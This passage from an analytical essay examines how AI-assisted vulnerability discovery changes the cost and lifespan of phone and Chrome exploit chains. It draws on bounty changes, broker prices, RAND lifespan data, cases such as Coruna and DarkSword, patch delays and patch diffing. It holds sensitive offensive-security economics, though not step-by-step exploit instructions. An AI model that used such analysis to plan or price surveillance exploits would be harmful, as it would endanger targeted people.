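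XBOW was also the first to receive the $250,000 for a full chain under those rules, an award it announced in October, about six months after Google introduced the rules. If many teams could build a Chrome chain for $50,000, more of them would probably have collected the reward by then, though some may have had claims pending. For now, AI seems to have made these chains much cheaper for a few experts without making them common.

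### The October reversal

Google raised many Chrome awards again on 13 October. *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Google quadrupled the base award for memory bugs. It will also pay $4,000 for a bug that lets an attacker crash the more privileged parts of the browser or read their memory in a controlled way, and up to $20,000 for one that allows controlled writing to memory. Google also brought back a $2,000 bonus for bugs found with new kinds of fuzzers and added a $2,000 award for medium-severity bugs that don't involve memory errors.

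The price of a basic memory bug rose fourfold between April and October, even though AI models improved over that period. If the price had followed the cost of finding bugs, it should have kept falling. This makes the spring cuts weaker evidence of how AI had changed that cost.

Google may have decided that it had cut rewards too far. The *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* said that Google wouldn't make up the difference when awards increased after a bug had earned its reward. In October, Google did apply the new, higher rates to reports filed after 30 April that were still waiting for a decision, which suggests it wanted to keep the goodwill of people who had reported bugs under the old ones.

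Reports may also take less time to read. By July Google had automated much of the work, and it estimated that this was saving hundreds of hours a month. Or the remaining bugs may have become harder to find after Google fixed so many. Google had raised Chrome awards for that reason before, saying in *Fewer bugs, mo’ money* (2014) that the increase recognised the extra effort of finding vulnerabilities in a more secure browser.

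But the reversal was only partial. In 2024 Google offered up to $90,000 for a controlled write outside the sandbox, according to MSSP Alert's *Google Beefs Up Chrome Bug Bounty Program*, so the new maximum for a similar bug is less than a quarter of the old one. A full chain earned about 2.8 times as much as such a bug in 2024 and earns 12.5 times as much now. Google's bonus for new fuzzers also rewards work that it thinks models do less well. It says that fuzzing is still especially good at finding bugs caused by interactions between distant parts of the code.

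The increases in awards for full chains are weaker evidence about AI than the cuts. Google tripled its award for a full Chrome chain in 2023 and set the current $250,000 maximum in 2024, long before AI agents could build such a chain. Apple attributed its increase to security hardening, and brokers gave the same reason for their higher offers.

### Why researchers accept less than brokers offer

Apple's $2 million is less than a third of the $7 million that Crowdfense advertises for an iPhone chain, but the gap in actual payments may be much smaller. If brokers pay 30 to 70 per cent of their maximum, as *Confirmed Historical Prices* suggests, a researcher would receive $2.1 million to $4.9 million. Apple's $2 million is just below that range, and the full Lockdown Mode bonus would raise it to $4 million. Both Apple figures are also maximums, so it could pay less.

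Google is much further than Apple from matching the brokers. By the same rule, Google would have to offer $1.5 million to $3.5 million to match Crowdfense's $5 million for an Android chain. That is at least six times the $250,000 it offered in 2025 for control of the kernel.

When researchers object that brokers pay more, Google replies that a broker also buys their silence, and that its customers may use the exploit against activists and dissidents. Someone who reports a bug to Google can publish the work and take credit for it, which can be worth more to a security company than the award. XBOW used its Chrome chain as an advertisement, which it could not have done if it had sold the chain to a broker.

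Reporting a bug also takes less work than selling an exploit to a broker. Google pays up to $15,000 for a single critical Android bug without a finished exploit, and Apple lets researchers claim an award for part of a chain before they complete the rest. A broker's customers usually want an exploit that works on many phones and that the seller will maintain. Many of the bugs AI finds would need months more work to meet that standard, if they could meet it at all, so a small bounty is the most their finders can realistically expect.

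Apple and Google don't pay for a bug that someone else has already reported, and Google doesn't pay people in Russia or in countries under sanctions. A researcher in Russia who finds an Android exploit chain may have to sell it to a broker such as Operation Zero to earn any money from it.

Phone makers often pay faster than brokers and with less risk to the seller. Apple can confirm an award as soon as it verifies a captured Target Flag, and it can pay before it fixes the bug. A broker may spread its payments over months and stop them if a patch breaks the exploit. If AI makes collisions more common, a smaller but quicker bounty becomes more attractive, even if the broker's advertised price stays the same.

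## How long chains last, and whether AI shortens their lives

A cheaper exploit chain saves its buyer money only if it lasts long enough. Suppose AI cut the cost of a chain from $5 million to $1 million. If the old chain lasted 18 months and the new one lasted less than about 110 days, a year of access would cost more than before. AI probably shortens the lifespans of chains, because more people now find the same bugs, but nobody has published a measurement of this for phone chains. Slow patching limits the effect. Google's researchers reported a zero-click bug in the Dolby audio decoder in June 2025, and 139 days passed before any Android phone got the fix.

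### RAND's 6.9 years

The most quoted lifespan for an exploit is an estimated average of 6.9 years, a figure that predates AI bug finding. It comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study in which Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined records from 2002 to 2016 of 207 exploits from a single group of exploit developers, which they call BUSBY. For 127 of the exploits, they measured the time from the day a developer found the vulnerability to the day an outsider made it public.

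A quarter of the exploits lasted about 1.5 years or less, half lasted no more than 5.1 years, and a quarter lasted at least 9.5 years. The mean was 6.9 years, which Ellis mistakenly quotes as the median. The mean is partly a projection because many exploits were still secret when the study ended. Ablon and Bogart calculated how long those would last by assuming that the risk of exposure stays constant as an exploit ages. Their margin of error for the mean runs from 5.4 to 8.8 years.

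Even if 6.9 years is right, it overstates how long a buyer could use an exploit on up-to-date software. The calculation leaves out 21 exploits whose vulnerabilities disappeared when the maker, apparently unaware of them, revised the code. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that they lose most of their exploits this way, and fewer because someone else finds the bug.

The study lists only three exploits for Android and none for iOS, compared with 93 for Windows and 56 for Linux. Its figures on trade are more useful for judging what a phone buyer might expect. Exploits that the group bought from outsiders and that later became public lasted only 1.4 years on average. A typical lease ran for about two years. One team said its customers were happy if an exploit stayed secret for 12 months, and the team itself preferred its exploits to stop working after 18 months so that it could sell new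 ones.

Some people in the trade disputed RAND's average of 6.9 years at the time. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, who put the average closer to one year, ranging from one month to three years. Sellers have an incentive to give short estimates, because they benefit when customers expect to need replacements, but his estimate is closer to what RAND found for bought exploits than to its overall average.

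The study also measured collisions, in which outsiders find and disclose a vulnerability the group already holds. This happened to 5.76 per cent of the group's stock in a typical year, 0.87 per cent over 90 days and 40 per cent over the whole 14 years. Ellis compares this with another 2017 study, by Herr, Schneier and Morris of Harvard's Belfer Center, which used public records of bug reports. It found a collision rate of 12.7 per cent overall and 21.9 per cent for Android.

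A chain is more exposed than a single bug because it fails when any of its parts does. If each of n vulnerabilities has a yearly collision rate of p, the chance of losing at least one within a year is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Yearly rate for each vulnerability | Chain of two | Chain of five |
|---|---|---|
| 5.76% (RAND) | 11% | 26% |
| 21.9% (Harvard, Android) | 39% | 71% |

This assumes that all the parts are equally easy to find and that finding one doesn't lead people to the others. In practice, finding one often does lead to others. Ablon and Bogart report that many researchers start searching any code where somebody has just found a bug. A seller with a spare part can also repair the chain.

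RAND compared one private collection of vulnerabilities with those that became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of government secrecy worry more about a rival agency finding the same bug and keeping quiet. A rival's secret discovery doesn't by itself shorten a chain's life.

### How long known phone chains lasted

Investigators have dated a few phone chains more precisely:

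| Chain | First known use | Discovery | Apple's patch | Known use before the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORCEDENTRY | February 2021 | 2021 | 13 September 2021 | About seven months |
| BLASTPASS | August 2023 | September 2023 | 7 September 2023 | About two weeks |
| Operation Triangulation | 2019 | 2023 | June and July 2023 | Up to four years |
| Coruna, newest chain | February 2025 | February 2025 | January 2024 | None recorded |
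| DarkSword | November 2025 | By March 2026 | By February 2026 | Up to three months |

Citizen Lab sent Apple the FORCEDENTRY files on 7 September 2021, and Apple released a patch six days later. BLASTPASS looks shorter-lived mainly because its start date is uncertain. The August date comes from Amnesty International, which later found an attempt against an Indian journalist that apparently used the same exploit. NSO may have used the exploit for months before that.

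Operation Triangulation was a spying campaign that the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered on its own employees' iPhones. The oldest traces of the campaign date from 2019, and Kaspersky analysed the chain in 2023. The chain had lasted four years at most, and may have been newer, because the attackers could have replaced every part since 2019.

Coruna, one of the two iPhone exploit kits that leaked in 2026, has the most detailed record. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes five chains made from 23 exploits, which together cover iOS 13 to iOS 17.2.1. Google captured parts of the kit in February 2025 from a surveillance vendor's customer. By then, Apple had already patched the newest browser bug for over a year. Google gives the versions each exploit targets and the version that fixed it, and Apple's release dates turn these into a rough timetable for the browser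 stage:

| iOS versions covered | Fixed in | Months since the previous fix |
|---|---|---|
| 13 to 15.1.1 | 15.2, December 2021 | |
| 15.2 to 15.5 | 15.6, July 2022 | 7 |
| 15.6 to 16.1.2 | 16.2, December 2022 | 5 |
| 16.2 to 16.5.1 | 16.6, July 2023 | 7 |
| 16.6 to 17.2.1 | 17.3, January 2024 | 6 |

Anyone who wanted to keep attacking up-to-date iPhones through the browser would therefore have needed a new first stage about every six months, and this was well before AI could have been shortening the lives of exploits. Coruna's developers may not have replaced theirs that often, since they could have written some of the exploits after Apple fixed the bugs. These are also one-click attacks, and browser exploits may not last as long as exploits for messaging apps.

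Other parts lasted longer. One kernel exploit covers iOS 15.2 to 17.2.1, just over two years of releases. Another exploit, which bypasses a memory protection, works up to iOS 17.4. The kit still stops at 17.2.1 because iOS 17.3 fixed the browser and kernel bugs it also needs. A seller in this position can keep several old parts and replace the broken ones, which costs less than building a whole new chain.

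The DarkSword chain combines six vulnerabilities, three of them zero-days, and targets iOS 18.4 to 18.7. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026), written for the advertising security company Confiant, notes that Google has seen it in use since November 2025 and that Apple had fixed all six bugs by iOS 26.3. Slashdot's *Apple Patches Decade-Old IOS Zero-Day, Possibly Exploited By Commercial Spyware* links a zero-day that Apple fixed in February 2026 to attacks using two browser zero-days fixed in December. These three bugs are probably DarkSword's zero-days, since the number and dates match. If so, the December patches broke the chain about a month after its first known use. The February bug had been in iOS for about a decade, so a bug's age is weak evidence of how long anyone had an exploit for it.

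These cases are too few and too unusual to give an average. Investigators only know about chains that somebody caught, and a vendor that attacks a handful of people may avoid notice for years. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Apple patches CoreGraphics zero-day used in 'extremely sophisticated' targeted attacks on iOS*, counted only two such zero-days patched by Apple in the first nine months of 2026. First known use is only the earliest infection that investigators found, so a caught chain probably lasted longer than its record suggests. But the record also omits chains that a patch breaks before any customer uses them, and counting those would lower the average. One exploit developer told Ablon and Bogart that about half of their team's exploits went unused.

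Investigators can also capture a phone chain when a customer uses it, so a chain can be short-lived even if nobody else would have found its bugs. None of the developers interviewed for the RAND study believed they had lost an exploit this way, but FORCEDENTRY, BLASTPASS and Operation Triangulation all ended after investigators examined victims' phones.

### What a year of access costs

A customer that wants uninterrupted access needs a new chain each time the old one stops working. If a chain costs B to build and lasts L years, the customer needs 1/L chains a year. Adding the yearly cost of upkeep, M, gives:

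yearly cost = B/L + M

Here upkeep means adapting a working chain to new phones and software, while replacing a chain that a patch has broken counts as building. With invented figures, the formula gives:

| | Build cost, B | Lifespan, L | Upkeep, M | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $5 million | 1.5 years | $1 million | $4.3 million |
| With AI, six-month lifespan | $1 million | 0.5 years | $1 million | $3 million |
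| With AI, break-even | $1 million | 0.3 years | $1 million | $4.3 million |
| With AI, three-month lifespan | $1 million | 0.25 years | $1 million | $5 million |

If upkeep costs stay the same and a chain costs a fifth as much to build, its lifetime can fall to a fifth of what it was, or 0.3 years, before access becomes more expensive.

The upkeep figure may be too low. Ellis estimates that on the hardest targets, maintenance costs more than discovery and development combined within 12 to 18 months of a chain entering use. For a $5 million chain, that means at least $3.3 million a year, which would raise the annual cost before AI to $6.7 million. If AI then halved upkeep and cut the build cost to $1 million, the chain would need to last only 73 days to break even. Cheaper maintenance would therefore keep customers' costs from rising even if chains lasted much less time.

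The formula assumes that the next chain is ready when the old one fails. Suppose instead that a vendor starts work on a replacement only after a patch breaks the current chain. If each chain lasts 18 months and takes three months to replace, the customer has access 86 per cent of the time. If AI shortens the lifespan to three months but cuts the replacement time to two weeks, that figure is 87 per cent, though with many more interruptions.

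Sharing a chain reduces each customer's cost but may also shorten the chain's life. Eight customers sharing the original chain would each pay about $540,000 a year, not counting the vendor's other costs and profit. Together they would also attack more phones, which would give investigators more chances to catch the chain.

### Whether AI makes collisions more common

Collisions in the AI era are easy to find among reported bugs, such as the iPhone kernel bug credited to ten finders and the Chrome bug that Google already knew about when XBOW used it. An attacker relying on either bug would soon have lost the use of it, but nobody publishes how many secret exploits these discoveries have broken.

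Ellis argues that the collision rates from 2017 are now a minimum, because AI has made it easier for everyone to search for bugs. He cites Big Sleep, Google's AI bug finder, which found the vulnerability CVE-2025-6965 before attackers could use it. This is the most direct case of AI stopping attackers from using a bug, but a single bug doesn't give a new collision rate.

Phone makers are also removing bugs much faster. In September 2026 Apple fixed 273 vulnerabilities across its products, and Zero Day Initiative's *The Apple Security Update Review for September 2026* (2026) calls AI-assisted discovery the "new normal". The risk to a secret bug depends on how many bugs remain. If there were 5,000 useful bugs and Apple fixed 1,000 such bugs a year at random, each would have a 20 per cent chance of being fixed within a year, and a chain of five would have a 67 per cent chance of losing at least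 one. If there were 100,000, the chain's risk would be about 5 per cent.

Fixes are also uneven, because defenders' AI tools find some kinds of bug more easily than others. An attacker can run the same tools first and avoid the bugs they find. Chains from well-equipped vendors might therefore keep much of their lifespan, while chains made from more obvious bugs fail quickly.

Geenens offers a more dramatic number as evidence that secret bugs are losing their value. The Zero Day Clock project measures the average time between a vulnerability's publication and the first detected attack, which fell from 21.5 days in 2025 to minus eight hours in July 2026. The average can be negative because attacks using zero-days begin before publication. But it covers all kinds of software and doesn't measure lifespan. An attacker who secretly uses a zero-day for two years lowers the average far more than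 one who uses it for a week, so longer lifespans could also lower it.

### How quickly makers fix reported bugs

After a defender finds a bug that an attacker's chain relies on, the chain keeps working until a patch reaches the target. Five fixes show how much extra time this delay can give an attacker. The last column uses the example of a $1 million chain with $1 million of upkeep, and assumes the worst case for the attacker, in which a defender reports the bug on the day the chain is ready.

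| Bug and product | Reported | Fixed | Days | Yearly cost of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolby decoder, Samsung phones | 26 June 2025 | 12 November 2025 | 139 | $3.6 million |
| Dolby decoder, Pixel phones | 26 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 193 | $2.9 million |
| BigWave driver, Pixel 9 | 20 June 2025 | 6 January 2026 | 200 | $2.8 million |
| Video driver, Pixel 10 | 24 November 2025 | February 2026 | 71 | $6.1 million |
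| WeChat calls | 24 July 2026 | 28 August 2026 | 35 | $11.4 million |

Before AI, access in this example cost $4.3 million a year. AI would still save the attacker money, even in the worst case, if fixes were as slow as those for the Dolby and BigWave bugs, but not if they were as fast as those for the Pixel 10 and WeChat. The WeChat exploit takes over only an app, so its row illustrates the effect of a fast fix, not the actual cost of that access.

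Most of the delay came after discovery, at stages where better bug finding doesn't help. According to Google Project Zero, the Pixel team didn't receive Dolby's fix until 8 October 2025, three weeks after Dolby first supplied one for Google's laptop system. Project Zero published the bug a week later under its disclosure rules, and Pixels remained vulnerable for another 82 days. Google had rated the Dolby bug only moderately serious because the decoder runs in a sandbox. It initially gave the BigWave bug the same rating, apparently because an attacker would need a foothold on the phone before using it. Both bugs seemed less urgent when considered separately, but an attacker with no prior access could combine them to take full control of the phone.

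Google has since changed its rules so that bugs like the Dolby one count as critical. It rated the Pixel 10 driver bug as highly serious, and Project Zero notes that its researcher had never before seen Google fix an Android driver bug within 90 days of his reporting it. Owners of other Android phones may wait longer, because carriers have to approve some updates and some manufacturers send them late or not at all.

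Tencent could act faster with WeChat because it controls both the app and the servers. Calif found that new versions of the app blocked its exploit after four weeks. A week later, a change on Tencent's servers protected everyone, including people who hadn't updated. If more phone makers and app companies could protect everyone this quickly, collisions would shorten chains' lifespans much more.

AI may also slow patching by producing more reports than makers can handle. When VulnCheck checked, few of the findings Anthropic had announced from Project Glasswing had become published CVEs, partly because some were still awaiting confirmation or a fix. An attacker can keep using a bug while it waits in that queue.

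### Cheap attacks on phones without updates

A patch stops a chain on updated phones, but it also helps attackers target phones that haven't been updated. They can compare the software before and after the patch to find the bug it fixed. Apple's fix for CVE-2026-86950 shows how quickly this can happen. On 28 September 2026, Apple patched this bug in CoreGraphics, the part of iOS that draws images and PDFs, after Meta reported it. Apple said someone may have used the bug against specific people on versions before iOS 27.

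Two days later, Calif published a PDF that triggers the bug. According to The Hacker News, its researchers compared iOS 26.7 with 26.7.1 and found that Apple had changed only one library. Apple made the same correction more than 20 times in code that calculates how much space a letter takes up. When coordinates were very large, the old code set aside too little memory and wrote outside it. The PDF crashes an unpatched iPhone, but taking over the phone would require much more work.

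Reyes (2026) reports in *Apple Backports CoreGraphics Zero-Day Fix to Older iPhones* that iPhones too old for iOS 26 got the fix in late October, about four weeks after newer models. For most of that time, anybody could download Calif's file and start building an exploit for the older phones.

AI can make this analysis cheaper. The Hacker News doesn't say whether Calif used AI on the CoreGraphics bug, but in April Calif described a separate analysis of a patched Apple kernel bug as "autonomous". Ellis also cites CVE-Genie, a research system that reproduced 51 per cent of known vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025 for $2.77 each. Reproducing a bug is a first step, and most of those bugs were probably easier to trigger than one in an iPhone, but starting from a patch saves most of the search for the bug.

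Leaked kits save even more work because the exploits are already written. Google tracked the Coruna kit as it passed from a surveillance vendor's customer to suspected Russian spies, who used it on Ukrainian websites in the summer of 2025. By the end of the year, criminals in China were using it on fake finance sites. Google suspects a "second hand" market for exploits helped it spread.

Roshan and Stein describe another criminal operation, which they call MoldyRoost, that distributes such kits through online advertising. Between May and November 2026 they linked it to more than 480 advertising domains and targets in over 47 countries. Tapping one of the ads opens a web page that checks the phone's iOS version and selects a matching exploit kit. The kits can steal passwords, messages, photos and the recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets. The operators record which advertising campaign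 produced each stolen wallet.

Advertising suits old exploits because attackers can aim at phones that haven't been updated. Parker says ad platforms let buyers target users by iOS version, so an attacker with an exploit for iOS 18.5 can pay to reach only phones running that version. iVerify recorded DarkSword attacks on the same ordinary user by two separate groups, one through an Instagram ad that needed no tap and the other through a link. Both groups were apparently after cryptocurrency. A government vendor would have avoided using a zero-day so widely, but these criminals had little to lose because Apple had already patched the bugs.

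AI has played only a small part in these attacks so far. Skilled developers seem to have written the leaked exploits. The clearest trace of a language model is in Coruna's wallet-stealing software, where Google thinks a model may have written some of the comments. The next step would be to use AI to add exploits for newer iOS versions. MoldyRoost's leaked code refers to kits for phones already patched against DarkSword and for iOS 26.3, but those files are missing, so the operators may not have working exploits for either.

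Governments can also save money by using old bugs, as seems to have happened in the Pegasus attack on the Serbian activist. A vendor that can find out which software version a target is running can use an old chain where it still works and keep its zero-days for people who update promptly. Its expensive chains also last longer, because using them less often gives investigators fewer chances to catch them.
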